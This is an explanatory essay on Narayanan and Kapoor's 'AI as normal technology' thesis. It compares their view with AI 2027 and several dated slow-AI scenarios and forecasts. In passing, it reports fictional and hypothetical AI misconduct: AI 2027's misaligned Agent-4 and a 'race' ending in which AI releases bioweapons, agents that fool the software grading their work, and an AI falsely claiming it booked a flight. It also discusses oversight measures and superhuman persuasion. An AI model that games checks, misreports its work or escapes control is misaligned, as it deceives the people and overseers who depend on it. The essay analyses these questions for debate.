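# AI as normal technology: what a slow-diffusion future would look like

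## What does "AI as normal technology" mean?

"AI as normal technology" is the view that artificial intelligence will change society a great deal, but over decades and with people and institutions in control, roughly as electricity and the internet did. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor named the view in a long essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published on 14 April 2025. They are a professor and a PhD candidate in computer science at Princeton (Derek Thompson, *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, 2026). They previously wrote *AI Snake Oil*, a book on what AI can and cannot do, and plan to publish a book version of the new argument in 2027.

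Narayanan and Kapoor class AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity and the computer. Most of the economy ends up using such technologies, and they prompt further inventions. Narayanan and Kapoor argue against treating AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent, that will determine its own future. They see this tendency in both hopeful and fearful accounts.

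Narayanan and Kapoor offer the phrase as a description, a prediction and a prescription. They describe today's AI systems as tools, and argue that thinking of them as humanlike minds is inaccurate and of little help in understanding AI's effects on society. They predict that transformative effects will take decades to arrive, and that people will remain in charge of systems far more advanced than the current ones. They prescribe that we treat AI as a tool and keep control of it, which in their view requires neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough.

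The view is harder to test than it looks because its prediction depends partly on people following its prescription. In *Lab vs. Life*, an explainer whose draft Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed, Steve Newman reduces the essay to one prediction and one choice. The prediction is that there is no fast path to AI so general and intelligent that it no longer fits the pattern of past technologies. The choice is to keep humans in the loop, which Newman takes the essay to expect of people even once AI is good enough to make removing them tempting. If people chose otherwise and things went badly, a defender of the view could reply that the world had ignored the advice. Narayanan and Kapoor more or less grant this in their September 2025 follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, where they write that human and political decisions could bring about radically different futures, and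 that their view is as much a prescription as a prediction.

### Four stages, and one code editor

Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument for slowness on a four-stage framework adapted from the older theory of how innovations spread. *Invention* is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT. *Innovation* is the development of products and applications that use those methods. *Adoption* is the decision of one person, team or firm to use a product. *Diffusion* is the wider social process through which adoption rises, and for a disruptive technology it can require new norms, laws and kinds of organisation.

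An AI code editor shows the difference. Narayanan uses this example in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference with the same title as the essay. The invention is the large language model, which can write code on request. The innovation is the editor that companies build around the model so that programmers can use it on real projects. Adoption begins when individuals use the editor to make simple apps. For the last stage Narayanan writes only "extreme personalization", which presumably means that people come to have software made for their own needs instead of sharing a few standard packages. Much else would have to change first, including how companies sell software and who is responsible when a program with a single user fails.

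Narayanan gives each stage its own yardstick and its own brakes.

| Stage | The code editor | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) | Researchers herd around popular ideas |
| Innovation | The editor itself | Uplift studies (how much a tool helps professionals in realistic work) | The "last mile" from model to product; the capability-reliability gap |
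| Adoption | Individuals make simple apps | Surveys | Learning curves; safety |
| Diffusion | Extreme personalization | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

The capability-reliability gap is the difference between what a system can do on a good run and what it does dependably. It is one reason why a high benchmark score is evidence of progress in the top row of the table but only weak evidence of progress in the others. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the bar exam, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a lawyer's job is not to answer bar exam questions, and that the parts of legal work that matter most, such as preparing a filing, are also the hardest to grade. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, applies the stages in the table to law. A new model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it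 is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms adopt the tool en masse. On that reviewer's reading, Narayanan and Kapoor count most advances in generative AI to date as invention, with a little innovation.

Later stages also feed back into earlier ones, because inventors and product developers learn from what happens when people use the product. This takes little time when a computer can simulate the whole task. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, surpassed every human at chess after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, but Narayanan and Kapoor note that it took more than two decades, because each round meant putting cars on real roads and safety limited how quickly developers could scale up. They expect most consequential uses of AI to develop the way self-driving cars did. The code editor is an awkward case for their view because,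 as Newman observes, those who expect fast progress can argue that a lab can develop coding ability without much help from the outside world.

AI helps or harms people only when somebody uses it. A better method that stays in a laboratory does neither, so methods can improve very fast while society changes slowly. The view rests on this inference, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that their argument would hold even if researchers could speed up progress in methods at will.

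Narayanan and Kapoor often write that benefits and risks arise from deployment, but in their guide they insist that deployment, in the sense of making a capability available, is not diffusion, which depends on people using it. A company can offer a new capability to hundreds of millions of people in a day. Yet almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, which work through a problem before they answer, fewer than 1% of users ran one on any given day.

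The four stages set only the order of events, and all four could in principle happen within a year. Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to take decades because they also assume, explicitly, that AI is similar enough to past technologies that we should expect it to spread in the familiar way unless there is specific evidence to the contrary. Their main precedent is the electrification of factories. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power barely showed in the productivity statistics. Factory owners who switched to it found no large gain in efficiency until they had redesigned the whole factory around the production line and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor call their thesis almost tautological. That may be fair for the causal chain, but it isn't for the timescale, because someone can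 accept every stage and still doubt that the process will take decades.

### What "normal" does not mean

The title has misled people. In Prospect, the writer Ethan Zuckerman says he is deeply sympathetic to the argument but worried by the word "normal". Thompson, writing a year after the essay came out, tells his readers early on that it did not call AI boring or unimportant. Narayanan and Kapoor had tried to prevent this misreading in the essay's second sentence, where they count even electricity and the internet as normal, and they returned to the point in their guide under the heading "Normal doesn't mean mundane or predictable". They think "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but that it would not have signalled their disagreement with people who treat AI as an exception to history.

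They are more doubtful than many of their critics that AI's social effects can be predicted. The social effects of a powerful technology emerge from the way people and the technology interact, so nobody can predict them from the technology alone. AI companions surprised most observers, as did "AI psychosis", the name for delusions that some people develop in conversation with flattering chatbots. The election manipulation that many had called imminent had not materialised when they wrote. AI's social effects in three to five years are "anyone's guess", even if one counts only the spread of capabilities that already exist.

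Narayanan and Kapoor expect that "impacts will be slow and gradual even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly", so it is also a misreading to think their view depends on AI progress stalling. Weak new models, high benchmark scores and breakthroughs are therefore not evidence for or against it. They found it strange that interest in the essay surged after GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, disappointed many users.

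The thesis is not entirely independent of AI's capabilities, however. A footnote to the guide acknowledges that the whole thesis might be wrong, and is more likely to be wrong if AI comes to improve itself. Most readers compare the thesis with another story about AI, which helps explain why.

### AI 2027 and the fast alternative

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story about the near future. The AI Futures Project published it on 3 April 2025, coincidentally eleven days before the essay. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it engaging. In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds AI systems mainly to speed up its own AI research. China steals one of them in February 2027. By September OpenBrain has Agent-4,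 which does AI research better than any human and whose goals differ from those its makers intended. A whistleblower tells the press in October, and a committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to keep using Agent-4. The story then has two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain continues, and in mid-2030 the AI releases biological weapons in major cities (quoted in Cityview, 2025) and humanity dies out. In the "slowdown" ending, outside researchers help build a superintelligence that people can monitor, and it answers to a handful of company and government officials. Rodriguez and Cox, who put the story's readership in the millions, sum up the two endings as extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

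*Strong AGI* (artificial general intelligence) has had many meanings. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement the two teams published in November 2025, defines it as AI systems that learn, adapt, work autonomously and coordinate with each other at least as well as top humans, and that can do virtually everything humans do, faster and more cheaply.

*Recursive self-improvement* is AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better still. Kokotajlo and colleagues measure it with a "progress multiplier", the number of weeks of ordinary research on algorithms that OpenBrain, the company in their story, gets through in one week with AI's help. The multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027, 10 in June and about 50 in September. The story allows for bottlenecks. In March 2027 OpenBrain runs the equivalent of 50,000 of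 the best human programmers at 30 times human speed, but its research on algorithms goes only four times as fast because code is one input among several. Later, the scarce input is computing power for experiments. But these shortages are inside the company, and OpenBrain's AI finds ways to do more with what it has. Narayanan and Kapoor focus on bottlenecks outside the company, such as the need to learn from real use and the habits of organisations, which they write "cannot be overcome by improving their technical design".

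A *fast takeoff* is a jump from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI within months or a few years. In *AI 2027* it takes nine months, from AI that outperforms the best human programmers in March 2027 to superintelligence, which is much better than the best human at every cognitive task, in December. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the real pace could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster. Narayanan and Kapoor reject fast takeoff and consider the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent.

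The two views differ on how soon strong AGI will arrive. In the joint statement, Kapoor and colleagues agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, or at least until it is close. They also agree that if somebody develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, things will not be normal at all, and the framework will have failed. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect this. They think nobody can build strong AGI in a lab, because it would have to learn from the world, at the world's pace. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, wrote in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that it expects recursive self-improvement to begin within two to ten years. Capabilities therefore do matter to the normal technology view at one threshold, because a system that could adapt to a workplace as well as the best new hire would do for itself much of the adapting that has always taken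 people so long.

### A forecast is not a scenario

*AI 2027* is a scenario, a connected story of one possible future, though people often quote it as a claim that superintelligence will arrive in 2027. A forecast is a claim with a probability or a date attached, and its author can believe it without believing any particular story about how it comes true. Each detail in a scenario makes the whole less likely, since all of them have to come true, but writers accept this because the details give readers something concrete to dispute.

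Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen gave median forecasts for strong AGI that were later than the date in their scenario. 2027 was their modal year, the single most likely one. A median is the date by which a forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened, and it can fall well after the mode when the later possibilities are spread over decades. At publication, Kokotajlo's median was 2028, and Lifland's and Larsen's were 2031. By November 2025, according to Kapoor and colleagues, these had moved to 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2035 for Lifland and 2033 for Larsen. If 2027 ends without strong AGI, the scenario will have been wrong about the date, but all three forecasts could still prove right.

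Narayanan and Kapoor have declined to write a scenario of their own. When the *AI 2027* team asks what the world will look like in 2027, they answer that it will look pretty much like 2025. When pressed about 2035 or 2045, they reply in their guide that writing such scenarios is only meaningful within the other side's worldview. Their essay describes what they call the median outcome, but it gives no probabilities and no date more specific than "decades", so it isn't quite a forecast. They are more specific in the joint statement, where they expect that for at least the next 50 years there will be many jobs that humans do better than the best AI.

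## What future did its authors describe?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep working, but mostly in jobs that differ from today's. In Part II of their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they describe a world where AI is far more advanced than it was in 2025 and people spend more and more of their work time telling AI systems what to do and checking the results. People and organisations remain in control in this world. Because Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, they need a reason to think that people will stay in charge.

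### How people keep control

Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument on a distinction between capability, what a system can do, and power, the ability to change one's environment. Modern humans are biologically similar to their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor count AI among those tools, so they think better AI makes people more powerful too. They therefore compare AI acting alone with people using AI.

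Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people would lose control of AI in two steps. Capable systems would acquire power, and then people would be unable to stop them from misusing it. Researchers who worry about superintelligence tend to think nobody can prevent the first step, so they work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Narayanan and Kapoor want to prevent the first step. A bank, for example, can use a very capable system without giving it the authority to move money.

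That would be a poor defence if AI could talk the bank's staff into handing over the authority. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that it won't be able to, because they think there are few real tasks at which human limits are so severe that AI can far outperform people. Chess is one, since it rewards fast calculation. Running a nuclear reactor also requires superhuman speed in places, but engineers build narrow automatic tools for those parts and people control the rest. They expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In their view, an experiment in which a chatbot gets someone to give a £20 bonus to charity doesn't count against the second prediction, since people often give to charity anyway. They admit that the predictions need to be more precise. The one about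 persuasion matters because they expect AI to be much easier to control if fears of superhuman persuasion turn out to be unfounded.

Newman summarized the view as people choosing to keep humans in the loop. Narayanan and Kapoor use the phrase more narrowly, to mean that a person approves every action, and they expect that arrangement to fail. Either the reviewer will start approving actions without checking them properly, or a less careful competitor will win. They prefer methods that engineers already use on other dangerous or complicated systems, such as audits, live monitoring, automatic shut-offs and strict limits on access. Under this approach, an AI system that pays a company's invoices might have access to one account, stop above a set sum and refer odd cases to a person, and the company would check a sample of its payments every month.

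### What people would do at work

Narayanan and Kapoor see a precedent for this kind of work in factories. Most jobs before the Industrial Revolution were manual, and machines gradually took over many of the tasks involved. Factory workers now monitor assembly lines, program robots, check quality and deal with breakdowns, as well as doing tasks that still need more dexterity or judgement than machines have. Someone from 1750 might not have recognised much of this as work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change office work as thoroughly.

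They also quote a passage about truck drivers from Karen Levy's book *Data Driven*. Drivers keep refrigerated food at the right temperature, inspect the truck twice a day, make repairs, load and unload, talk to customers, fill in paperwork and spend hours moving around crowded freight yards. Levy expects some of these tasks to be automated, but much later than highway driving. The example shows that a job can continue after its best-known task is automated. It is weaker evidence that the remaining work will consist of controlling AI. Inspecting the truck and watching the freight are a kind of oversight, but unloading and repairs are just tasks that machines can't do yet.

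The other part of the new work is specification, which means stating exactly what you want. This takes much of the effort in an outsourced software project. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) describes many kinds of knowledge work as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich", in which AI compresses only the middle layer, execution. People still have to decide what to make and take responsibility for it once it is in use.

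Narayanan took the idea further in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote to machine-learning researchers in Seoul that July. He compared the future knowledge worker to a crane operator, who doesn't lift the load but decides where it goes. He also compared the change to the move from rowing boats, where the rowers also steer, to large modern ships, where engines have replaced the rowers and dozens of specialised roles are concerned with where the ship should go and how to get there. Narayanan expects a similar shift from building things to evaluating them, because AI is best at tasks whose results a computer can check. He suggested that half the papers at a conference like that one should perhaps be about evaluation, though he admitted he was making the number up. He also predicted new scientific jobs studying what AI systems have found and working out why it is true.

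Companies will often be tempted to remove these people and let AI do whole jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor think that market forces will do most to stop them, with help from regulation, because badly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be worth using. Their main evidence is self-driving cars. Waymo, which they credit with a strong safety culture, pulled ahead of its rivals, while Cruise lost its licence and later shut down, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They believe that safety was part of the cause. But this evidence comes from a few companies in an industry where crashes are visible and easy to trace to a company. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe social media as a counterexample. Its harms were hard to trace to a product, TikTok pushed its competitors to rely more on recommendation algorithms, and regulators were slow. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport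 and others to resemble social media. An AI system that rejects good job applicants without anyone noticing seems closer to social media, so the market may not keep people in control of it.

### What could go wrong in this world

People can stay in control of AI and still cause harm when they or their organisations use it to pursue their own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor list the risks of growing inequality, massive job losses in particular occupations, worse working conditions and more power in fewer hands. They also worry that AI could weaken the free press, reduce trust between people, and lead to mass surveillance and democratic backsliding. The Industrial Revolution similarly brought crowded cities and harsh, exploitative work, and socialism arose partly in response. Narayanan and Kapoor think the harms they list are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence, but that if AI is normal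 technology, these harms matter far more than the catastrophic risks.

It is hard to predict which occupations will lose jobs to AI. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor named copywriting and translation as occupations that had already seen substantial job losses. A year later, Narayanan told an audience in Seoul that the number of human translators had stayed more or less stable, and cited translation as a job that survives even very good AI.

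Of the problems on the list, concentrated power most undermines the rest of the future that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. They rely on careless companies going out of business, but concede that this is little comfort if one company's AI runs almost every consumer device and fails before the company goes under. They therefore oppose policies that would restrict powerful AI to a few developers, even though such policies might help contain a superintelligence. They also want governments to strengthen safety nets and to consider taxing AI companies to pay for journalism and the arts.

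"AI as Normal Technology" excludes military AI on the grounds that it involves classified capabilities and unusual dynamics that need a separate analysis. The paper argues that countries have little reason to race each other in deploying unsafe civilian AI, because the accidents would mostly happen at home, and it points out that there was an arms race in nuclear weapons but none in nuclear power. By the same reasoning, competition would put the most pressure on human control in the armed forces, which makes the exclusion a large omission.

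### Why there is no timeline

Narayanan and Kapoor do not know what comes after the world they describe, and because they reject fast takeoff, they see no need to look further ahead yet. They compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity or computers.

Narayanan and Kapoor replied to the *AI 2027* team that dated scenarios make sense only within that team's worldview. If AI's capabilities drive events, as that worldview holds, anyone who can predict the capabilities can work out roughly what happens to society and when. But if events depend mainly on what firms, voters and legislators decide to do with AI, a dated scenario has to guess at a long series of decisions that nobody has made. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor write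 that human choices could bring about even the future described in *AI 2027*.

The best evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's position is *What 2026 looks like*, a year-by-year forecast that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. They call its predictions about the technology eerily accurate, but say that its predictions about society mostly did not get even the direction right, which Kokotajlo conceded in a conversation with one of them. This is only one forecast, but Kokotajlo is unusually good at forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should prepare to react quickly to surprises and not take false comfort from predictions.

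The *AI 2027* authors consider the lack of concrete scenarios a deficiency, and they have a point, because a forecast without dates can't be shown to be running late. If AI has barely changed office work by 2040, Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that they always said decades. They did offer predictions meant to show whether AI was behaving like normal technology, including the ones about forecasting and persuasion and another that AI will continue to spread slowly through work where mistakes have serious consequences. The first two test their reasons for expecting people to stay in control but not the pace of change, and the third has no number attached. A government planning pensions, or a 20-year-old choosing what to study, would like to know whether "decades" means two or five.

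They could also be more specific without contradicting themselves. In the guide they write that people's habits tend to change slowly but predictably, while institutional reform is much more uncertain. Air traffic control, for example, still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not replacing it. If habits are predictable, someone who holds their view could predict when AI use will spread while leaving its social consequences open. Narayanan moved a little in this direction in the keynote, when he said that we will have fundamentally reorganised work "a couple of decades from now", although he added that nobody knows what the result will look like. Their refusal to be more specific is convincing for AI's effects on politics and culture, but much less so for adoption.

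Narayanan and Kapoor's planned book, which they intended to finish in late 2026, may settle some of this. In their newsletter's list of their main essays, whose latest entries date from August 2026, they still say they are expanding the original essay into a book. The list includes no chapter or excerpt.

### The joint statement

Narayanan and Kapoor came closest to giving dates in their joint statement with the *AI 2027* team, which Asterisk published. It grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, where Kapoor, Larsen and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Carlini then brought both teams together and drafted a list of what they agreed on.

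The two teams agreed that by 2027 or 2028 AI systems might saturate every capability benchmark that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had cited in their technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. Saturating a benchmark means matching or beating expert humans on all of it, and they thought a single system might do this on every benchmark without special tuning for each. They also agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that the world in early 2029 would probably look basically as it did when they wrote, with people still employed to do most things and AI unable to discover new science independently.

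None of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. A human travel agent might choose a departure time you dislike, but won't send you to London by accident. An AI system might get lost on the website, book nothing and then claim it had booked the flight. Both teams think such rare errors are hard to eliminate, so a system can do a task well on average and still have worse failures than any human would. They expect AI to be useful by then wherever a person can reasonably check its work, but perhaps not where failure is unacceptable.

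The claims about benchmarks and flights concern what is possible, so no outcome could refute them. The claim about early 2029 is a much better test because it concerns what will probably happen, although the *AI 2027* team accepts it "only barely".

The two teams draw different conclusions from nearly everything they agree on. The agreement that matters most to their dispute is that AI will be normal only until strong AGI exists. Until then, when AI takes over a task, the people who did it can probably move to another. AI research itself speeds up only moderately, because automating one part of it leaves another part as the bottleneck. Strong AGI would end this pattern because, by definition, it would also be better than people at moving to the new tasks.

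| Both teams accept | Narayanan and Kapoor conclude | The *AI 2027* authors conclude |
|---|---|---|
| AI is normal before strong AGI, and would not be if strong AGI arrived within a decade | Strong AGI needs long feedback from the real world, and if it comes slowly their framework may still be useful | Strong AGI will more likely than not arrive within a decade, and AI may stop being normal shortly before it |
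| AI may soon saturate most benchmarks | Benchmarks are poor measures of real work, so high scores do not mean AI can replace workers | The gap is real but smaller, and some benchmarks are good evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research |
| AI may still fail at simple errands in 2029 | A dependable fix will probably take much longer than ten years | A fix is plausible within five years and probable within ten |
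| AI will matter at least as much as the internet | It will follow the path of earlier general-purpose technologies | AI more important than any earlier technology will follow very quickly |
| Nobody has solved alignment | Other ways of controlling AI can manage its effects | Those other ways will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman |

They also agree on a good deal of policy. Both want independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government, and both say that a secret burst of AI progress inside one company would be dangerous. Neither would let current AI systems run data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies or government decisions on their own. The *AI 2027* team considers this last rule provisional and thinks it might make sense to hand important decisions to AI once somebody has rigorously shown that it is safe. Narayanan seems to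 disagree, since he said in Seoul that a future in which AI owns companies and hires and fires people would be dystopian even if the AI were aligned.

The two teams are now working together on measurements that could show early which future is arriving. Narayanan and Kapoor's 50-year claim about jobs will help little with that, because they do not say how many jobs count as "many". They also expect AI to automate most cognitive tasks in the long run, just as machines now do most physical work. Their claim would fit a world in which nine in ten workers still did something better than AI, and it might also fit one in which only one in ten did.

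## Who has written the slow future with dates?

Narayanan and Kapoor won't put dates on their future, but others have published slow futures with dates, including a consultancy, a British government office, a programmer and an AI researcher. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) also graded dated predictions he had made eight years earlier.

Most of these writers expect a slow future because they expect AI to disappoint, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to be slow to use it. Until about 2030 the two futures might look much the same to an office worker, with modest growth and few lost jobs. They would diverge if a lab found a much better method. That could end the slow period within a couple of years if weak AI was the only obstacle, but it would have far less effect if the obstacle was how long hospitals, courts and banks take to change.

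### Futures in which AI stalls

Scott Alexander invited people who thought *AI 2027* was wrong to write their own version, and Taylor Gordon Lunt, a programmer, responded with *My AI Predictions for 2027*. He posted it on LessWrong, a forum where people have long discussed AI risk. He predicts that by the end of 2027, AI will not outperform most programmers or AI researchers, will make him less than 25% more productive, and will have taken many jobs only in a few specific fields. He expects people to acknowledge that large language models are levelling off. But he also expects the market for AI companions to at least double, and AI to stay on task much longer without supervision.

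Lunt bases this on a distinction between shallow and deep thinking. Shallow thinking is recall and step-by-step logic, including arithmetic of any length. Deep thinking is the unconscious search that produces a clever joke or a scientific idea. He thinks language models are badly built for deep thinking because they pass information through a fixed number of layers, 96 in GPT-3, and cannot go back a layer when a line of thought fails. He thinks writing out intermediate steps helps a little, but compares it to working on a hard problem while losing your memory every ten seconds and keeping only what you have written down. He admits that his argument is intuition from his own coding work and that he can't prove it.

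A new design that was good at deep thinking would remove Lunt's main reason for expecting a quiet few years. He thinks AI will eventually be a major problem, but not by 2027. His view is therefore closer to *AI 2027* with later dates than to Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

*AI in 2035*, by the AI researcher Thilo Stadelmann, covers a longer period and has a different purpose. Stadelmann says he wanted to describe a future worth working towards, not to predict accurately. He gave his assumptions to four chatbots, argued with them over several rounds, and edited more than 8,000 words of output into an essay. He assumed that nobody makes a leap towards AGI, that generally useful AI agents are ten years away, and that developers learn to build "pro-human" AI, which doesn't weaken its users' independence or relationships. He also assumed that methods inspired by the brain will let AI learn continually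 and cut its need for computing power by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

His story has three overlapping phases. Between 2025 and 2028, valuations of AI companies fall, a contained "AI winter" follows, and freely available models catch up with the stalled commercial ones. Between 2027 and 2031, public agencies start buying pro-human systems, and a certificate for such systems starts to work like an organic food label. Between 2030 and 2035, the cheaper learning methods reach the market, so small firms and community centres can run their own AI and the big labs lose their advantage.

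Stadelmann cites Narayanan and Kapoor among his reasons for doubting that superintelligence is near, but his scenario has weaker AI and much quicker institutions than theirs. In it, a certification movement remakes a whole market in about four years, which would be remarkably fast by the standards of Narayanan and Kapoor, whose example of reform is air traffic control.

Two policy organisations have also written futures in which AI stalls. In "Plateau", a story in the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures*, AI developers hit a "data wall" in 2026, and their agents learn to fool the software that checks their work instead of mastering the tasks. In 2027 attention moves to smaller, cheaper models that run locally, and by 2029 the story splits into a hopeful ending and a chaotic one. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues,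 2026) sets out four paths, from stalled to accelerated progress. The paths differ in how far AI improves and don't cover how quickly people adopt it.

### A steady climb

The fullest year-by-year story is Implement Consulting Group's *The hum of progress* (2025), which the consultancy calls a thought experiment. It centres on the "agentic horizon", the length of time an AI agent can work towards a goal by itself. The horizon starts at one hour in early 2026 and grows by an hour every six months, reaching four hours in the summer of 2027, eight hours (a full working day) in the summer of 2029, and eleven hours in 2030.

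In 2026 junior employees complain that AI is taking their work, but most economists find no sign of it in the statistics. In 2027 the cost of running AI falls by 95%, and a few prominent experts side with the young workers. The bubble in AI infrastructure bursts in 2028, and construction stops for a year. A body such as the IMF then confirms that youth unemployment has risen noticeably, and governments form working groups that achieve little. Investment recovers in 2029. By 2030 AI generates 60–70% of social media content, and few professionals refuse to use it. Throughout, AI adds about 2% to world GDP, just enough to prevent a recession. The scenario also has a version without the crash, in which the later events arrive about a year sooner.

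They acknowledge that the data might suggest exponential growth in the horizon, but they chose a straight line because they thought it better reflected the difficulty of science and the bottlenecks of integration and validation. But integration and validation mostly slow people's use of AI, and here they slow the growth of its abilities. Use spreads quickly in the story, and by 2028 telling an interviewer that you don't use AI can lose you the job. AI that improves slowly but is adopted quickly is nearly the reverse of what the normal technology view describes.

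The straight-line projection also came into doubt within months. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) cites a measurement by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, which put the horizon at 12 hours in February 2026. That was three months after the consultancy published its story, and already above the story's figure for 2030. The two measures differ, because METR counts software tasks by how long they take a person and requires the AI to succeed only about half the time, whereas Implement Consulting Group had useful office work in mind. If the two are comparable at all, AI reached the capability projected for 2030 without workplaces changing as projected, which is what someone who expects use to lag behind capability would predict.

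### Capable AI and cautious users

The Government Office for Science, which advises the British government, wrote five scenarios so that officials could test policies against them. It gives no probabilities and assumes the government does not intervene. It scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on six uncertainties, including capability, adoption and worker displacement, so a reader can see what makes a scenario slow.

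| Scenario | Capability | Adoption | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| *Normal technology view (no scenario)* | *3 or more* | *1 or 2* | *low* |

The last row is an addition, for a scenario the Government Office for Science did not write. The Office explains that it generally assumed better AI would lead to more adoption. It accepts that legal, organisational and cultural barriers could keep adoption low even if AI became very capable, with fewer people losing their jobs as a result.

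Slow Burn is closer to the missing scenario than one would expect from its scores. Its capability score of 1 means the low end of what is plausible for 2030, yet by then AI writes nearly all code and outperforms experts at cybersecurity. Progress slows after 2028 because computing power and specialised data run short and current designs reach their limits. Organisations also restrict what AI may do because they worry about errors and legal liability and find it hard to reorganise. A market correction in 2028 slows British growth without causing a recession, most of the displaced workers are in junior roles, and populist parties campaign against AI. By 2040, AI's economic legacy might resemble that of information technology in the 1990s. The scenario combines slowing technical progress with slow adoption and gives no way to tell which matters more.

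Open Frontier has almost the same AI. The main difference is that models anyone can download and adapt are nearly as good as the best commercial ones, so firms can build AI into their work cheaply, and they give it more freedom. This raises adoption by two points and leads to layoffs in finance, technology and professional services.

In Augmented Growth, AI can do most of what a remote worker does, including jobs that take an experienced person a month. Law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks. They direct teams of AI agents and check the results, and unemployment stays stable because many new roles appear. This is very like the working life that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, but it arrives decades earlier than they expect. Growth has already returned to the rates of the early 2000s, and the economy could expand by as much as a third over the 2030s,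 or just under 3% a year. The scenario's outlook to 2040 includes a warning that the reasons for keeping people involved may stop applying in more and more occupations.

The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) includes a similar pair of scenarios for 2030. In the "co-pilot economy", AI improves in small steps and businesses change gradually. In "stalled progress", workers' skills and firms' adoption lag, and the economy stagnates. Stalled progress is slow partly for the reason Narayanan and Kapoor give, but they expect slow adoption to end in a large transformation. Belshaw's *The world is rarely as neat as any scenario* quotes another scenario, under the heading "AI is a normal technology", in which adoption stays slow even after somebody develops true AGI. That goes further than Narayanan and Kapoor, who accept that strong AGI within a decade would break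 their framework.

The closest thing to a dated future with very capable AI and slow effects is a set of survey forecasts for the United States, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* summarises. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2026), the respondents were 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with excellent records and 401 members of the public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but economic growth of only 2.5% a year.

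The survey also asked about a "rapid" case in which AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Economists gave this a 14% chance on average. Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* reports that in this case the median economist expected growth of 3.3% in 2030 and 3.5% in 2050, while AI experts expected 3.7% and 5.3%. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* reports that economists expected 55% of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050 in the rapid case, compared with 59.2% if AI progressed slowly and 62.6% in 2025. So they think most adults would still be in the labour force 20 years after AI surpassed people at many tasks. The medians don't show why, but some economists may expect slow adoption, and others may think that the tasks AI can't do will hold back the rest of the economy.

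The main dated texts compare as follows. A dash means that the writer made no forecast.

| Text | Horizon | AI capability assumed | Pace of adoption | Jobs | Growth | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunt | End of 2027 | Language models level off | Companions spread; little effect on software projects | Large losses only in a few fields | — | No committee with power to pause AI |
| Implement Consulting Group | 2026–2030 | Tasks of 1 hour, rising to 11 | Fast, though few use it to the full | Youth unemployment rises | AI adds 2% to world GDP; crash in 2028 | Working groups with little result |
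| Government Office for Science: Slow Burn | 2030, outlook to 2040 | Progress slows after 2028 | Wide use, little autonomy | Mostly junior roles affected | Minimal gain | Populists oppose AI |
| Government Office for Science: Augmented Growth | 2030, outlook to 2040 | Average human level at most cognitive tasks | Fast, within limits of computing power | Unemployment stable | Early-2000s rates | Allies share safety standards |
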